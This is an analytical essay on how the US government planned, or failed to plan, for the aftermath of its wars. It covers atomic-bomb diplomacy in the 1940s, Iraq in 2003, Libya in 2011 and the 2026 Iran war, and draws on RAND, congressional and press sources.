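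This argument is strong for 1946 but weaker for 1944, when the two countries were allies and Stalin had not yet made the bomb an urgent priority. Bohr had argued that the timing mattered. Still, nothing suggests that an earlier and franker approach would have persuaded Stalin to accept inspectors. Oppenheimer, who had more reason than most to blame Washington, wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer" (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). He also thought that the Americans should have negotiated directly with Soviet leaders instead of relying on the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972), likewise lists neglect of Soviet needs among the features of the talks.

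Even if a treaty was out of reach, the government needed a plan for living without one. In June 1945 Stimson had suggested a fallback to Truman: accumulate enough bomb material to avoid being caught helpless. Few people seem to have worked out what that would take. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs. The United States had about seven at the end of that year, but the number was so secret that the planners did not know it. None of the bases they meant to use could load the bombs. Earlier planning could have fixed these problems, because fixing them did not require Stalin's cooperation.

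### The five tests

The U.S. government left less time to plan for the atomic bomb than for the occupation of Germany. The Interim Committee had ten weeks before the test, although Bohr had raised the question of international control a year earlier. Roosevelt's delay was not an honest deferral, because the Hyde Park memorandum set no date for reconsidering international control. The government had another four years after Trinity because the Soviet program was slow, but it stopped seriously seeking an agreement in less than two.

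Nobody was in charge of postwar nuclear planning for long. Stimson came closest, but he retired in September 1945, and the committee he had created was temporary. Responsibility passed to Byrnes, then to Acheson's committee, and then to Baruch, who brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy.

The Manhattan Project cost about two billion dollars and employed more than a hundred thousand people, while a handful of busy officials and scientists worked part-time on planning for after the war. More money would probably not have helped the planning much, since Lilienthal's five consultants wrote the most detailed plan of the period in about two months. A similar group could have started in 1944 if Roosevelt had allowed it.

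The most important assumption was how long the American monopoly would last. The Interim Committee heard estimates ranging from a few years (Bush and Conant) to twenty (Groves), and it should have tried to resolve the disagreement but never did. Bush and Conant turned out to be almost exactly right, but in early 1946 Truman still believed Groves.

No rule required the government to have postwar plans ready before it used the bomb. The Franck Report came closest to proposing one, because it urged the government to consider the postwar consequences before bombing a city. Any delay in wartime could cost lives, which partly excuses Truman for going ahead. But telling Stalin about the bomb and proposing talks, as the Interim Committee had suggested, would not have delayed the bombing.

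## Iraq, 2003: plans that existed and were not used

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, several hundred American officials, officers and Iraqi exiles worked on plans for the country after Saddam Hussein's fall. RAND, a research organization that studied the war for the US Army, judged in *After Saddam* (2008) that some of their ideas look prescient in hindsight, but that few if any influenced the serious planning for the war. When American troops took Baghdad that April, they had no orders to keep the peace there.

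### Who planned, and for what

The State Department began planning in the fall of 2001 with the Future of Iraq Project. Tom Warrick, an official in its Middle East bureau, brought Iraqi exiles together in 17 working groups on subjects such as oil, public health and local government. They wrote more than 2,000 pages. *Pre-War Planning for a Post-War Iraq* (Mendenhall, 2005) presents the project as a thorough effort that the Pentagon disregarded. RAND is more guarded, noting that the papers set no priorities and assigned no tasks, so they could not have been carried out as written, though they could have been the basis for a plan.

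USAID, the US foreign aid agency, started preparing for postwar Iraq in the summer of 2002. By the time the war began, it had awarded contracts to repair infrastructure and support schools, and had urged the military not to bomb telephone exchanges. At the Army War College, Conrad Crane and Andrew Terrill listed 135 tasks that an occupation would involve. They expected that for the first six months the military would be solely responsible for 70 of these and would share responsibility for another 28 with civilians. RAND considers their list the most comprehensive that anyone produced, but it came out only in February 2003.

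The military had more time to plan. On November 27, 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, to plan Saddam's removal. A month later, its commander, General Tommy Franks, told President Bush that the phase after the fighting would last "years, not months". The ground forces' headquarters eventually wrote a separate plan for that phase. Its name, Eclipse II, recalled the Allied plan for occupying Germany.

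The staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy in the White House, ran a steering group on Iraq that met three times a week. A working group under it wrote detailed plans for refugees and food shortages but only vague plans for reconstruction, because its members thought Iraq would need little rebuilding.

The British government also planned during 2002. According to *Planning post-conflict reconstruction in Iraq* (Rathmell 2005), the minister for international development opposed the war, which limited her department's part in the planning. Martin Howard, the deputy chief of British defence intelligence, later told Parliament that he knew of no explicit work on how to police Iraq after the conflict.

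Both governments had a reason to plan quietly. They were asking the United Nations for support, and open preparations for an occupation would have suggested that they had already decided on war. The Pentagon gave the office that handled its Iraq policy a deliberately dull name, the Office of Special Plans. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, said afterward that a more explicit name "might have undercut our diplomatic efforts".

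### An office two months old

By October 2002 Bush had apparently decided that the Defense Department should run postwar Iraq. Several countries and agencies had divided up reconstruction in Afghanistan, and this time he wanted one department in charge. But he did not issue the order until January 20, 2003, two months before the invasion. None of the officials whom RAND interviewed could explain the delay, though some guessed that the White House was protecting the talks at the United Nations or could not find the right person for the job.

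The order led to the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance. Its head, Jay Garner, was a retired general who knew Iraq from an earlier relief operation. Feith told him to coordinate and integrate the plans others had already made, but he had only eight weeks to do it. His staff spent much of that time finding desks and computers, getting vaccinated and learning to handle weapons. He thought he needed at least 300 people before leaving for the Middle East, but he left with 151. Other departments and the Pentagon itself were slow to lend him staff.

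On February 21 and 22, Garner gathered several hundred officials in Washington to rehearse the occupation. They went through 23 Iraqi ministries one by one and had to name a stand-in as the senior American adviser for 17 of them. When the question of who would keep order came up, Central Command's representatives said the military would defeat Saddam's forces but would not provide security after he fell, and nobody could say who would. Garner's staff later warned senior officials that soldiers had to be ready to keep order if the Iraqi police could not, and got the same answer.

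The rehearsal exposed the most dangerous gap in the plan a month before the invasion, as a day-after exercise should, but the people with the power to fix it did not.

### State against Defense

Garner first heard of the Future of Iraq Project at this rehearsal, when Warrick described its findings. He hired Warrick immediately. Three days later Rumsfeld told him to let Warrick go, saying the decision came from too high up for him to overturn. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Mendenhall quotes, Rumsfeld told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, that the work had to go to people who were "truly committed to this".

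Pentagon officials suspected that the State Department's warnings about the aftermath were really attempts to stop the war. They had some grounds, since many diplomats preferred tighter sanctions to an invasion. But the suspicion made honest planning almost impossible. Supporters and opponents of the war tended to disagree about whether rebuilding Iraq would be manageable, so an official who described a difficult aftermath sounded like an opponent. Mendenhall reports that in early 2002 the Pentagon ordered its staff to stay away from war games on Iraq that the State Department and the CIA had organized.

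The State Department also weakened its own position. Its bureaus sent representatives who expressed different and sometimes contradictory views at meetings, which frustrated the other participants.

One dispute was over who should govern Iraq at first. The Office of Special Plans wanted an interim government made up mostly of exiles, perhaps formed before the war started, so that the United States could hand over power quickly. The State Department and the CIA objected that Iraqis would not accept a government of exiles. The National Security Council's staff should have settled such disputes, but RAND found little sign that it did. The staff issued its guidance on postwar Iraq in late March, after the war had begun.

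### The day of and the day after

In his memoirs, Franks recalls telling officials in Washington to "pay attention to the day after" while he took care of "the day of". Those officials, meanwhile, were relying on Central Command to plan for security after the fighting.

In December 2002, Central Command rehearsed its war plan. Gary Luck, a retired general advising the exercise, asked what the military would do once the fighting ended, and no one had a ready answer. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then ordered the creation of Task Force IV, a team of 58 under a one-star general, to plan Phase IV and become the core of a postwar headquarters. On the first day of Garner's rehearsal, the team sent its superiors ten questions that it needed Washington to answer, such as what law would apply in Iraq, who would control the money and what to do with the Iraqi army, but received no reply.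 The ground commander disbanded the team ten weeks after it formed.

Chowning (2008), in *How to Fail at Post-hostilities Planning at the Operational Level*, holds Franks chiefly responsible for the failure to plan for the aftermath. By July 2002 Central Command had run at least five war games on the combat plan and none on the aftermath. In his judgment, Task Force IV left behind only 32 slides, which nobody could have carried out as a plan. He goes too far in claiming that there was no real plan for Phase IV, since the ground headquarters wrote a long one, but he is right that Franks gave the aftermath little attention.

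The US military had made the same mistake in Panama, as Chowning also shows. Before the 1989 invasion, one group of officers planned the combat and another, in a separate building, planned the aftermath under the code name Blind Logic. The two groups rarely met, to preserve secrecy. Looting broke out as soon as the invasion began, and the general in command later called his neglect of Blind Logic the greatest mistake of his career.

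The separation hurt Garner's work just as much. For weeks he had told senior officials that he intended to start work in Basra as soon as troops had secured it. In the second week of March he learned that most of the army would drive straight to Baghdad, and that his office was supposed to follow 120 days later. His staff waited in a Kuwaiti hotel, 45 minutes from the military headquarters, while looters ransacked Baghdad. The staff began to arrive in the city on April 21. Three days later Rumsfeld told Garner that Bush was sending Paul Bremer, a former diplomat, as his envoy. Bremer soon replaced Garner's office with an occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority.

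### How many soldiers

On February 25, 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that postwar Iraq would need "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told a House committee that this was "wildly off the mark". He said he found it hard to imagine that keeping the peace would take more troops than the war itself.

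Wolfowitz's sensible-sounding reasoning went against recent experience. An army can defeat another army by destroying part of it, whereas keeping order requires soldiers or police in every district at once. In Kosovo, the NATO-led force had started with about 20 soldiers for every thousand inhabitants. Shinseki could also draw on his own service in the Balkans and on studies by his staff. RAND collected the estimates that were circulating.

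| Source of the number | Troops in Iraq after major combat |
|---|---|
| Administration's goal for the fall of 2003 | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| Task Force IV, briefing in February 2003 | at least 200,000 |
| Franks, in 2002 | up to 250,000 |
| Task Force IV, answering Shinseki | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| Same ratio of troops to inhabitants as in Kosovo | 526,000 |

The lowest number is the troop level officials hoped to have after several months, so it is not strictly comparable with the rest. It was still based on the assumption that Iraqi soldiers and police would keep order almost from the beginning. The officers who estimated how many brigades the occupation would need made the same assumption about the police. They also started with the units they expected to have and spread them across the map. According to one official, nobody calculated how many troops the job would require if the supply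 were unlimited.

The ground headquarters came closest to addressing the problem. In early 2003 its planners tested their plan, and one officer led a "red team" to find its weaknesses. Some of the planners concluded that a quick victory would break the Iraqi government's control of the country and leave American troops in the wrong places to restore it. They expected crime and an influx of terrorists, and recommended deciding in advance which borders and buildings to protect.

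Their commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, kept the combat plan. He thought the Iraqi army was the greater immediate danger, and he did not have the troops to deal with both. His reasoned choice was much easier to defend than Wolfowitz's confidence. McKiernan did let the planners write Eclipse II, but the final draft is dated April 12, three days after Baghdad fell.

By then the force was smaller than the planners had expected. Turkey had refused to let American ground troops cross into northern Iraq, and one of the divisions the planners were counting on was still unloading in Kuwait. Rumsfeld and Franks then stopped the deployment of another, the 1st Cavalry, without consulting the planners. In Baghdad, a city of about six million people, commanders had perhaps 15,000 soldiers available for security, or 2.4 for every thousand inhabitants.

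### Three weeks of looting

Looting began as soon as the regime collapsed, and Rumsfeld described the lawlessness as "untidiness". Within days, crowds had ransacked and burned nearly every government building in Baghdad and most of its hotels, museums, schools and hospitals. The air campaign had deliberately spared many of these buildings. In Mosul, the largest city in the north, 31 people died on the first day of unrest.

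American soldiers mostly stood by. Many tank crews could not patrol on foot because the Army had not expected them to act as peacekeepers and had never issued them heavy body armor. The 3rd Infantry Division, which helped take the city, later said that commanders also held back because officials in Washington insisted the United States was a liberator and not an occupier. As a result, commanders avoided measures an occupier may take, such as imposing a curfew or ordering civil servants back to work.

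The looting also ruined the plan for governing. Garner's staff had expected to replace the top officials of each ministry and let the rest carry on, but the civil servants went home and the police disappeared. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's main force, said of the regime his troops had removed that "everything below it fell apart." Some of the police came back, but Rathmell writes that they could not impose order because Saddam had relied on his relatives, his party and his secret services to do that.

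When the occupation formally ended in June 2004, Iraq was producing about as much electricity as before the war, and water supplies had improved. But oil output was only 1.1 million barrels a day, largely because of sabotage, compared with a prewar peak of 2.5 million.

### The army and the Baath Party

The US government did have policies on Saddam's army and his ruling Baath Party, but its own envoy departed from them. In March 2003 Bush endorsed recommendations on both from the National Security Council's staff. The regular army would stay in its barracks and help with rebuilding, because dismissing hundreds of thousands of soldiers at once would put them on the street with nothing to do. About 25,000 full party members, just over one percent of government employees, would lose their jobs.

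Bremer arrived in Baghdad on May 12. His orders that month barred senior party members from public jobs and, on May 23, dissolved the armed forces and the Defense Ministry.

These orders may have mattered less than critics suppose. Most soldiers had already deserted, and most senior Baathists had left their posts as the regime crumbled. Rathmell estimates that the orders affected perhaps one percent of party members, and thinks they gave "legal sanction" to a paralysis that had already set in. But the army could still have been called back, and after May 23 that was no longer the policy. The Americans had to build a new army, and by December 2004 they had trained 3,500 of the planned 27,000 soldiers, according to Mendenhall.

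### The price

Before the war, the administration refused to say what it would cost. Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's economic adviser, estimated between $100 billion and $200 billion, but Rumsfeld would not endorse any number because he said the future was unknowable. By early 2005 the government had spent about $128 billion. That figure must include most of the cost of the fighting, although Mendenhall describes it as the cost of rebuilding.

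Reconstruction alone eventually cost far more than anyone had prepared for. When the war started, USAID was choosing contractors for a little over $1 billion of work. By 2009 Congress had appropriated about $50 billion for relief and reconstruction, according to the summary by the special inspector general for Iraq reconstruction in beSpacific's *Hard Lessons*. The New York Times, which obtained an earlier draft of the inspector general's history, called the effort a "$100 billion failure", a figure that presumably includes Iraqi money. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in beSpacific's *Draft Report*, Pentagon planners who disliked the idea of rebuilding a foreign country had crippled the effort before the invasion, and turf wars and violence then damaged it further.

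Most of the deaths also came after the milestone. The American military lost 143 people up to the end of major combat in May 2003, and more than 1,350 in the next two years. Nobody kept a comparable count of Iraqi deaths in those first months.

### Feith's defense

Feith rejects the charge that the administration had no plans. In *Did the Administration fail to develop plans for post-war Iraq?*, an extract from his memoir *War and Decision*, he describes a "massive amount of work" by many agencies. He says officials in Washington wrote short policy papers, while Central Command was responsible for detailed operational plans, including those for security. Some of the dangers they prepared for, such as mass hunger and large numbers of refugees, never came about. Feith gives Franks much of the credit, because his fast campaign left little time for these problems to develop.

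He is right that planning took place, and RAND and Rathmell agree. He also has a point about refugees. People stayed at home partly because the war was short and partly because Saddam's government had handed out food in advance.

The defense is weaker on security. Feith himself lists severe disorder and a power vacuum among the problems officials had anticipated. If so, somebody should have had orders and troops to deal with them. Central Command's officers had said at a government-wide meeting in February that they would not do this, so it is no defense to say it was their job. Rumsfeld could have settled the matter that afternoon, since both Franks and Garner reported to him.

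Feith is more persuasive on the insurgency, which he says no one predicted with any precision. Crane and Terrill had warned that Iraqis would grow suspicious of a long occupation, and McKiernan's planners had discussed a possible insurgency but did not think it would change their plans. Feith also concedes that officials across the administration thought of postwar reconstruction as something that would happen after the war, which he writes "turned out to be a major error".

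### Whether any plan could have worked

David Hendrickson and Robert Tucker, two American political scientists, argued in 2005 that no plan could have rescued the occupation. In their view, the worst troubles followed almost inevitably from the invasion itself.

Even a perfect plan would have had to contend with the condition of Iraq and a shortage of troops. By 2003 Iraq only looked like a modern state. Rathmell describes a country where organized crime had taken over much of the economy, the ministries had decayed, and people had almost no experience of politics without violence. A force as large as Kosovo's relative to population would have needed about as many soldiers as the entire active-duty US Army, so planners who asked for one would not have got it.

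But some things went well, mostly where planners had set specific tasks and assigned troops to them. A brigade of 2,300 paratroopers was assigned to secure the oil fields around Kirkuk, and the fields survived. Army Rangers seized the Haditha dam on the night of April 1 and held it for more than two weeks. In Baghdad, a company of Marines guarded the Oil Ministry, which escaped the looting that hit nearly all the other ministries. Guarding a dam is easier than policing a city, and the speed of the advance gave Saddam's men little time for sabotage. Still, a single company was enough to protect the Oil Ministry, so a few thousand soldiers assigned to specific buildings could have saved many of the other ministries.

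RAND accepts that nobody can prove what better planning would have achieved, but infers that the insurgents would have had less room to organize if American troops had imposed order from the start. That seems reasonable for the first few months. It is much less clear that any plan would have achieved the goal of a stable and democratic Iraq.

Even if Hendrickson and Tucker are entirely right, the neglect still mattered. An honest plan would have shown Bush, while he could still decide against the war, that the end state was probably out of reach or would require far more than he expected. Their argument excuses the planners for what happened after April 2003, but not the leaders who invaded without finding out whether the end state was achievable.

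### Judging the planning

The government had nearly sixteen months between Rumsfeld's first order and the invasion. By that measure, its planners had more time than those who prepared for the atomic bomb. But most of the work on the aftermath started in the second half of 2002, and the office meant to unite it started in January 2003. Officials left unanswered every request to decide who would police Baghdad, and they did not openly defer the question by recording it to answer later.

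Someone was also formally responsible for postwar planning for Iraq. Bush put the Defense Department in charge so that soldiers and civilians would answer to the same person. Rumsfeld had the money and authority but took little interest in using them to plan for the postwar period, and Garner, who was interested, could not give orders to the troops.

Garner had 151 people and Task Force IV had 58 places, while the invasion force numbered about 140,000. A larger civilian staff would not have been enough, because most of the tasks that Crane and Terrill had listed fell to the army. Above all, the plan lacked soldiers with instructions to carry out those tasks.

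Iraq does worst on testing assumptions, although several people tried. Luck's question, Garner's rehearsal, the ground planners' red team and Shinseki's testimony all challenged the belief that Iraqis would keep order themselves, but none of them changed the plan. The humanitarian planners had worked through a range of scenarios, which was probably easier because nobody saw preparing for refugees as an argument against the war. Overconfidence contributed to the failure, and Aaron Rapport's account of how leaders think about distant events may partly explain that overconfidence. The bureaucratic quarrel also kept the doubts from reaching anyone who would act on them.

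The aftermath plan could not have stopped the invasion either. Richard Haass, who headed policy planning at the State Department, recalled that in July 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told him the decision to confront Iraq had already been made. Congress authorized force that October, three months before Garner had an office. Bush chose the invasion date, so he could have required that someone have the job of policing Baghdad before it began. On March 5, two weeks before the war, he asked Franks about Phase IV. According to Chowning, Franks replied that the idea was to have a "mayor" in every major Iraqi town, and the preparations for war continued.

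## Libya in 2011 and Iran in 2026: the record after Iraq's lessons were known

After Iraq, officials and members of Congress from both parties broadly agreed that the United States had to prepare better for the aftermath of its wars. Between 2004 and 2019 they created a planning office, a corps of civilians, new orders for the military and a law on fragile countries. The office and the corps were near their largest when NATO bombed Libya in 2011, yet President Obama later said he had failed to plan for the aftermath. Both were gone by February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the Trump administration has published nothing that shows an adequate plan for the aftermath there.

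### A civilian office and its corps

Colin Powell set up the Office of the Coordinator for Reconstruction and Stabilization at the State Department in July 2004. It had 37 people at the start of 2005 and grew slowly to somewhat under 200. Its job was to watch unstable countries, write plans for them in advance and have civilians ready to go, which Jay Garner had tried to do in eight weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping and Stabilization Missions Abroad*, the office asked intelligence analysts twice a year for a list of the weak states most likely to fall into crisis, so it could choose some as test cases for planning.

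The most ambitious part of the reform was the Civilian Response Corps, which the Bush administration wanted to have 4,250 members. 250 officials could leave within 48 hours and another 2,000 within 30 days. A reserve of 2,000 people from outside the federal government, such as local officials and retired civil servants, would follow within two months.

Congress was slow to pay for any of this. The office received about $14 million up to 2007. For 2010, its best-funded year, the Obama administration asked for $323 million, and Congress approved $150 million and then took back $70 million. Congress never funded the reserve. The 30-day group shrank from 1,062 trained members in January 2011 to 590 a year later. The 48-hour group had 131 by then.

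The office also met resistance from the State Department's regional bureaus, which were used to running the response to crises in their regions. In November 2011 the department replaced the office with the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations. Serafino (2012), in *In Brief*, counted 166 staff at the new bureau, 64 of them contractors. The bureau planned to cut the 48-hour group to about 50 people, and it had already closed the corps' warehouse in Virginia and disposed of its vehicles and radios. It concentrated on using small teams to prevent violence. In Liberia, for example, an American investigator helped a local commission study a video of a deadly shooting at an election rally, and they spotted three gunmen, including a policeman and a senior member of the presidential guard.

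This was useful work, but it had little to do with running a country after its government falls. The bureau's model assumed that large stabilization missions were highly unlikely. Serafino also reported the opposite view, that the United States would intervene again and soldiers would end up doing the civilians' work.

### Orders for the military and a law on fragile states

In November 2005, a Pentagon directive told the armed forces to give stability operations a priority comparable to combat. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.05* (2009) kept that priority and required "proficiency equivalent to combat operations". Its replacement, *DoD Directive 3000.05 Stabilization* (2018), gave the military a smaller role. It still told planners to include stabilization as early as possible, on the grounds that combat success would not last without it. But it put the State Department in charge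 and made USAID responsible for carrying out most of the civilian work. The military would support them, preferably with few troops. This division of labor was reasonable as long as the civilian agencies could do their part.

The Global Fragility Act, which Trump signed in December 2019, was meant to prevent weak countries from collapsing. It required ten-year strategies for five priority places, and The Borgen Project's *Global Fragility Reauthorization Act HR 3005* lists Libya among them. Howell's *Global Fragility Reauthorization Act* (2026) reports that the agencies managed only two years of joint programs under the act. Two former officials who helped run it argue in Just Security's *Global Fragility Act 2.0?* that it was beginning to work. They say surveys in the border areas of coastal West Africa found that people trusted the security forces more and communities fought each other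 less. These results were early, and the officials were assessing their own program.

### What the 2025 reorganization removed

On May 29, 2025, the State Department sent Congress a plan to merge, shrink or close about 300 bureaus and offices, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *State Department Unveils Reorganization Plan* (2025). The plan abolished the stabilization bureau, as FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group, noted. In 2008 Congress had written the bureau's predecessor into permanent law, which was supposed to prevent anyone from dismantling it without Congress's consent. By autumn 2025 the administration had dismantled the bureau anyway, along with USAID.

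The cuts also removed more than $200 million in funding connected with the Global Fragility Act, and dozens of programs stopped, including some in Libya. The department assigned the act to a different office, but Just Security complained three months later that it had issued no guidance on what to do next. The Army kept its own institute for peacekeeping and stability operations but renamed it in 2025, and the new name puts assistance to foreign security forces first (Bortz, 2025, *New Name, Expanded Mission for Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute*).

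Some members of Congress wanted to rebuild the government's planning capacity. In August 2025 Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a bill to renew the Global Fragility Act, although PolicySoup's *S. 2678 (119th) Bill Overview* says the bill would end the act's work in Libya. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) included a new center for conflict analysis, planning and prevention. Meanwhile, no government office was doing the job Powell had created in 2004.

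The reorganization also affected the diplomats who would deal with a war in the Middle East. Tau (2026) reported in *How State Department cuts of Middle East experts affect U.S.'s handling* that more than 3,800 State Department employees had left by March 2026, some through ordinary retirement. The Near Eastern bureau lost more than 80, according to a dismissed employee whose count the department did not dispute. The department had also merged its Iran and Iraq offices.

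### Libya: a rescue that became regime change

In March 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's forces were closing in on Benghazi, the center of an uprising against him in Libya. The UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians but ruled out any foreign occupation force. With NATO air support, the rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi on October 20. NATO ended its mission eleven days later.

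Some planning took place during those seven months. The United Nations appointed Ian Martin, an experienced official, to prepare for the postwar period. A British-led team of specialists went to Benghazi in May to work out what the country would need. The planners knew what had gone wrong in Iraq, and the team advised against repeating Paul Bremer's decision there to disband the army.

The United States had more trained civilians available for Libya than it had for Garner in Iraq. Yet on January 6, 2012, less than three months after Gaddafi's death, the Civilian Response Corps had one member in Libya. The corps and its parent office had 51 people abroad, 30 of them in Afghanistan. The new stabilization bureau did not include Libya among its first priority countries. Obama wanted other countries to lead, and the new Libyan authorities did not want foreign troops. These preferences seem to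 explain the small American presence better than a shortage of people does.

Libyans elected a national assembly in July 2012, but the militias that had defeated Gaddafi kept their weapons. That September, attackers killed the US ambassador, Christopher Stevens, in Benghazi. By 2014 Libya had two rival governments and another civil war.

### The verdicts of 2016

In September 2016, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee published its inquiry into Britain's role in Libya. It found that the government had based its strategy on "erroneous assumptions" and an incomplete understanding of the evidence. Ministers had not recognized that the threat to civilians was overstated, or that the rebels included a significant Islamist element. The committee observed that the coalition had made Benghazi safe in less than a day and could then have tried diplomacy. Instead, by the summer of 2011 the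 mission had drifted into regime change, and the government had no strategy to support or shape Libya after Gaddafi. The committee held David Cameron, prime minister during the intervention, ultimately responsible.

In 2010 Cameron created a National Security Council, partly in response to complaints about the informal way Tony Blair's government had decided on Iraq. The decisions on Libya went through this council, but the failure still occurred. The committee rejected the claim that the danger from extremists was visible only in hindsight, since British officials had known about Libyan links to such groups before 2011. The Foreign Office answered that Gaddafi had been unpredictable and had the means and motive to carry out his threats. That is a fair defense of the first air strikes, but it does not explain why there was no plan five months later.

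Obama was harder on himself. When Fox News asked him in April 2016 to name the worst mistake of his presidency, he said it was probably "failing to plan for the day after" in Libya, though he still believed that intervening had been right. He told *The Atlantic* around the same time that he had expected European governments to be more invested in the follow-up because Libya was so close to them. The American and European governments had each left the follow-up to the other, much as Tommy Franks and officials in Washington had done with postwar security in Iraq in 2003.

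Obama and Cameron had learned one lesson from Iraq, which was not to occupy the country, but they seem to have thought that this was all the aftermath required. Even with a good plan, they would have had limited means to carry it out, because they had no troops on the ground and the Libyan government wanted none. But they could have foreseen this before they expanded the mission, and it was a reason to reconsider expanding it.

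### Iran: a war with several aims

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump told Iranians that once the bombing was over, their government would be "yours to take". Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said the operation would create the conditions for Iranians to take their destiny into their own hands. Jackson (2026), in *An Unlearned Lesson*, counts both overthrowing the Islamic Republic and keeping it from getting nuclear weapons among the war's aims.

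Trump's officials soon contradicted this. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth called the operation "not a so-called regime change war", but added that the regime had changed anyway, according to Fox News' *Hegseth defends Trump's Iran operation*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said regime change was "not the objective". Trump said he wanted to see it, as Newsday noted. The planners of the 2003 Iraq war had at least known what outcome they were supposed to bring about.

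### Who was supposed to govern Iran

In February, before the attack, the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the views of US intelligence agencies, concluded that neither limited air strikes nor a long campaign was likely to put a new government in power, even if Iran's leaders died. Two people familiar with the assessment described it to the Associated Press, whose report appeared in Fortune (2026). The council also found that no strong or united opposition was ready to take over, and that the ruling establishment would try to preserve continuity, according to Air Force Times' *Prewar US intel found intervention in Iran wasn't likely to change leadership*. On March 8 Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who is reportedly even more hardline than his father, to succeed him.

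Officials had given some thought to a successor. After protests swept Iran in January, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff spoke several times with Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah. The Jerusalem Post also reported that agencies had debated since January what Khamenei's death would change, without reaching a consensus. Trump told an ABC journalist that the United States had identified possible new leaders, three according to Business Today (2026), but that the opening strikes had killed them. If this is true, either nobody had checked the possible successors against the target list, or somebody had and the strikes went ahead anyway.

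Trump also had Venezuela in mind as a model. American forces had captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and his government had carried on under Delcy Rodríguez as acting president. On March 5 Trump said he had to be involved in choosing Iran's next leader, "like with Delcy in Venezuela", according to Fortune (2026). This approach needs little stabilization because the old state keeps running, but it depends on finding a leader willing to cooperate with Washington. On March 8 Iran's clerics picked someone else. Kurtzer and Miller (2026), in *Trump's National Security Decisionmaking Is Broken*, do not think a cooperative leader can replace a sustained postwar policy even in Venezuela.

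Officials disagree about whether a fuller plan existed. One told The Intercept (2026) anonymously that the administration had no "endgame, or plan for the aftermath". Another, asked about the plan for postwar Iran, replied, "Whatever." The State Department rejected the premise that key decisions were made without meaningful input from experienced professionals. A White House spokesman said that Trump and senior officials make the decisions, and dismissed the critics as leakers unhappy that nobody had consulted them.

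The spokesman may have a point, because Trump relied on a very small circle and an official could sincerely but wrongly believe that there was no plan. Even so, a secret plan would have had a serious weakness, because the diplomats and aid workers who would have to carry it out knew nothing about it. *Regime Change in Iran, Underpants Gnomes, and the Phase II Problem* (Prieur, 2026) argues that the step between bombing Iran and changing its government was missing. The public evidence fits that account better than it fits a hidden plan.

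### Whether anyone owed Iran a plan

Lindsey Graham thought no American plan was necessary. He said on NBC that "it's not my job, it's not the president's job" to choose or even support a new government in Iran, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Trump pursues Iranian decapitation without a plan for what comes next*. Six months earlier he had sponsored the bill to renew the Global Fragility Act. The two positions are consistent if one thinks Washington should help fragile countries but leave enemies to settle their own affairs. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, compared the policy to breaking all the china and telling someone else to put it back together.

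Graham's position has a more careful defense. Destroying missiles and nuclear sites does not require a new government, and an article for the Council on Foreign Relations urged Trump in the second week of the war to settle for taming the regime instead of toppling it. The article pointed out that the United States and Israel controlled the air but had no partner on the ground. American support can also discredit the leader who receives it. In 2003 the State Department opposed a government of Iraqi exiles for much the same reason.

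This would be a good defense if the war had only those aims, but Trump had also told Iranians to take over their government and wanted a say in who led it. William Wechsler, who supported the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, argues in *A misguided war, a flawed deal, and a dangerous future* (2026) that Trump repeated George H. W. Bush's mistake of 1991, when Bush called on Iraqis to rise up and then stood by while Saddam's forces massacred them. In January 2026 Trump urged Iranian protesters to keep going because help was on its way, and the regime killed thousands of them. A government that encourages an uprising bears some responsibility for the people who join it, whether or not it sends an army.

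Much of the aftermath also had nothing to do with occupying Iran. Iran struck back at American partners across the region, as former officials and earlier war games had predicted, but Trump said, "Nobody expected that. We were shocked." Will Todman, a Middle East specialist writing in Friedman's collection *Can the United States Enable Post-Conflict Stability?*, found that only three of the nine countries Iran hit on the first day had an American ambassador. He added that the administration had no coherent strategy for the humanitarian crisis by early April, and that supplies placed in the region beforehand would have helped.

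As many as a million Americans were living in the Middle East, according to The Intercept (2026). The State Department waited until the third day of the war to tell them to leave, and by then much of the airspace had closed. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning. When asked why there was no plan for American civilians, Trump said that "it all happened very quickly". Both remarks appear in IBTimes UK's *Over 1M Americans 'At Risk' in Middle East War Zone*. The State Department denies that the job cuts hurt its response, and says it helped nearly 50,000 Americans and flew people out on more than 60 flights. Warning people earlier could have revealed the timing of the attack, which partly excuses the delay but not the lack of preparation to help them once the attack was public.

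### The position by late summer 2026

Trump had expected to win in four to six weeks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War at Six Months*. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire, and a memorandum in June stopped the large-scale fighting, but by late August the two sides had exchanged more strikes over alleged violations. The Islamic Republic was still in power, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil, remained badly restricted. Trump had turned to economic pressure, hoping to break the regime or make it negotiate. The Washington Examiner's *State Department plans to send diplomats back to Middle East* (2026) described peace talks as floundering even as diplomats returned to the embassies they had left.

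Steven Cook, one of the Council's experts, called the situation a strategic defeat unless Washington could reverse it. That judgment may be premature, since Iran's government is under so much pressure that it could still fall. The February intelligence assessment is stronger evidence about the planning because it predates the war. The administration was told that the collapse some of its members hoped for was unlikely, and it attacked without a visible plan for the government's survival either.

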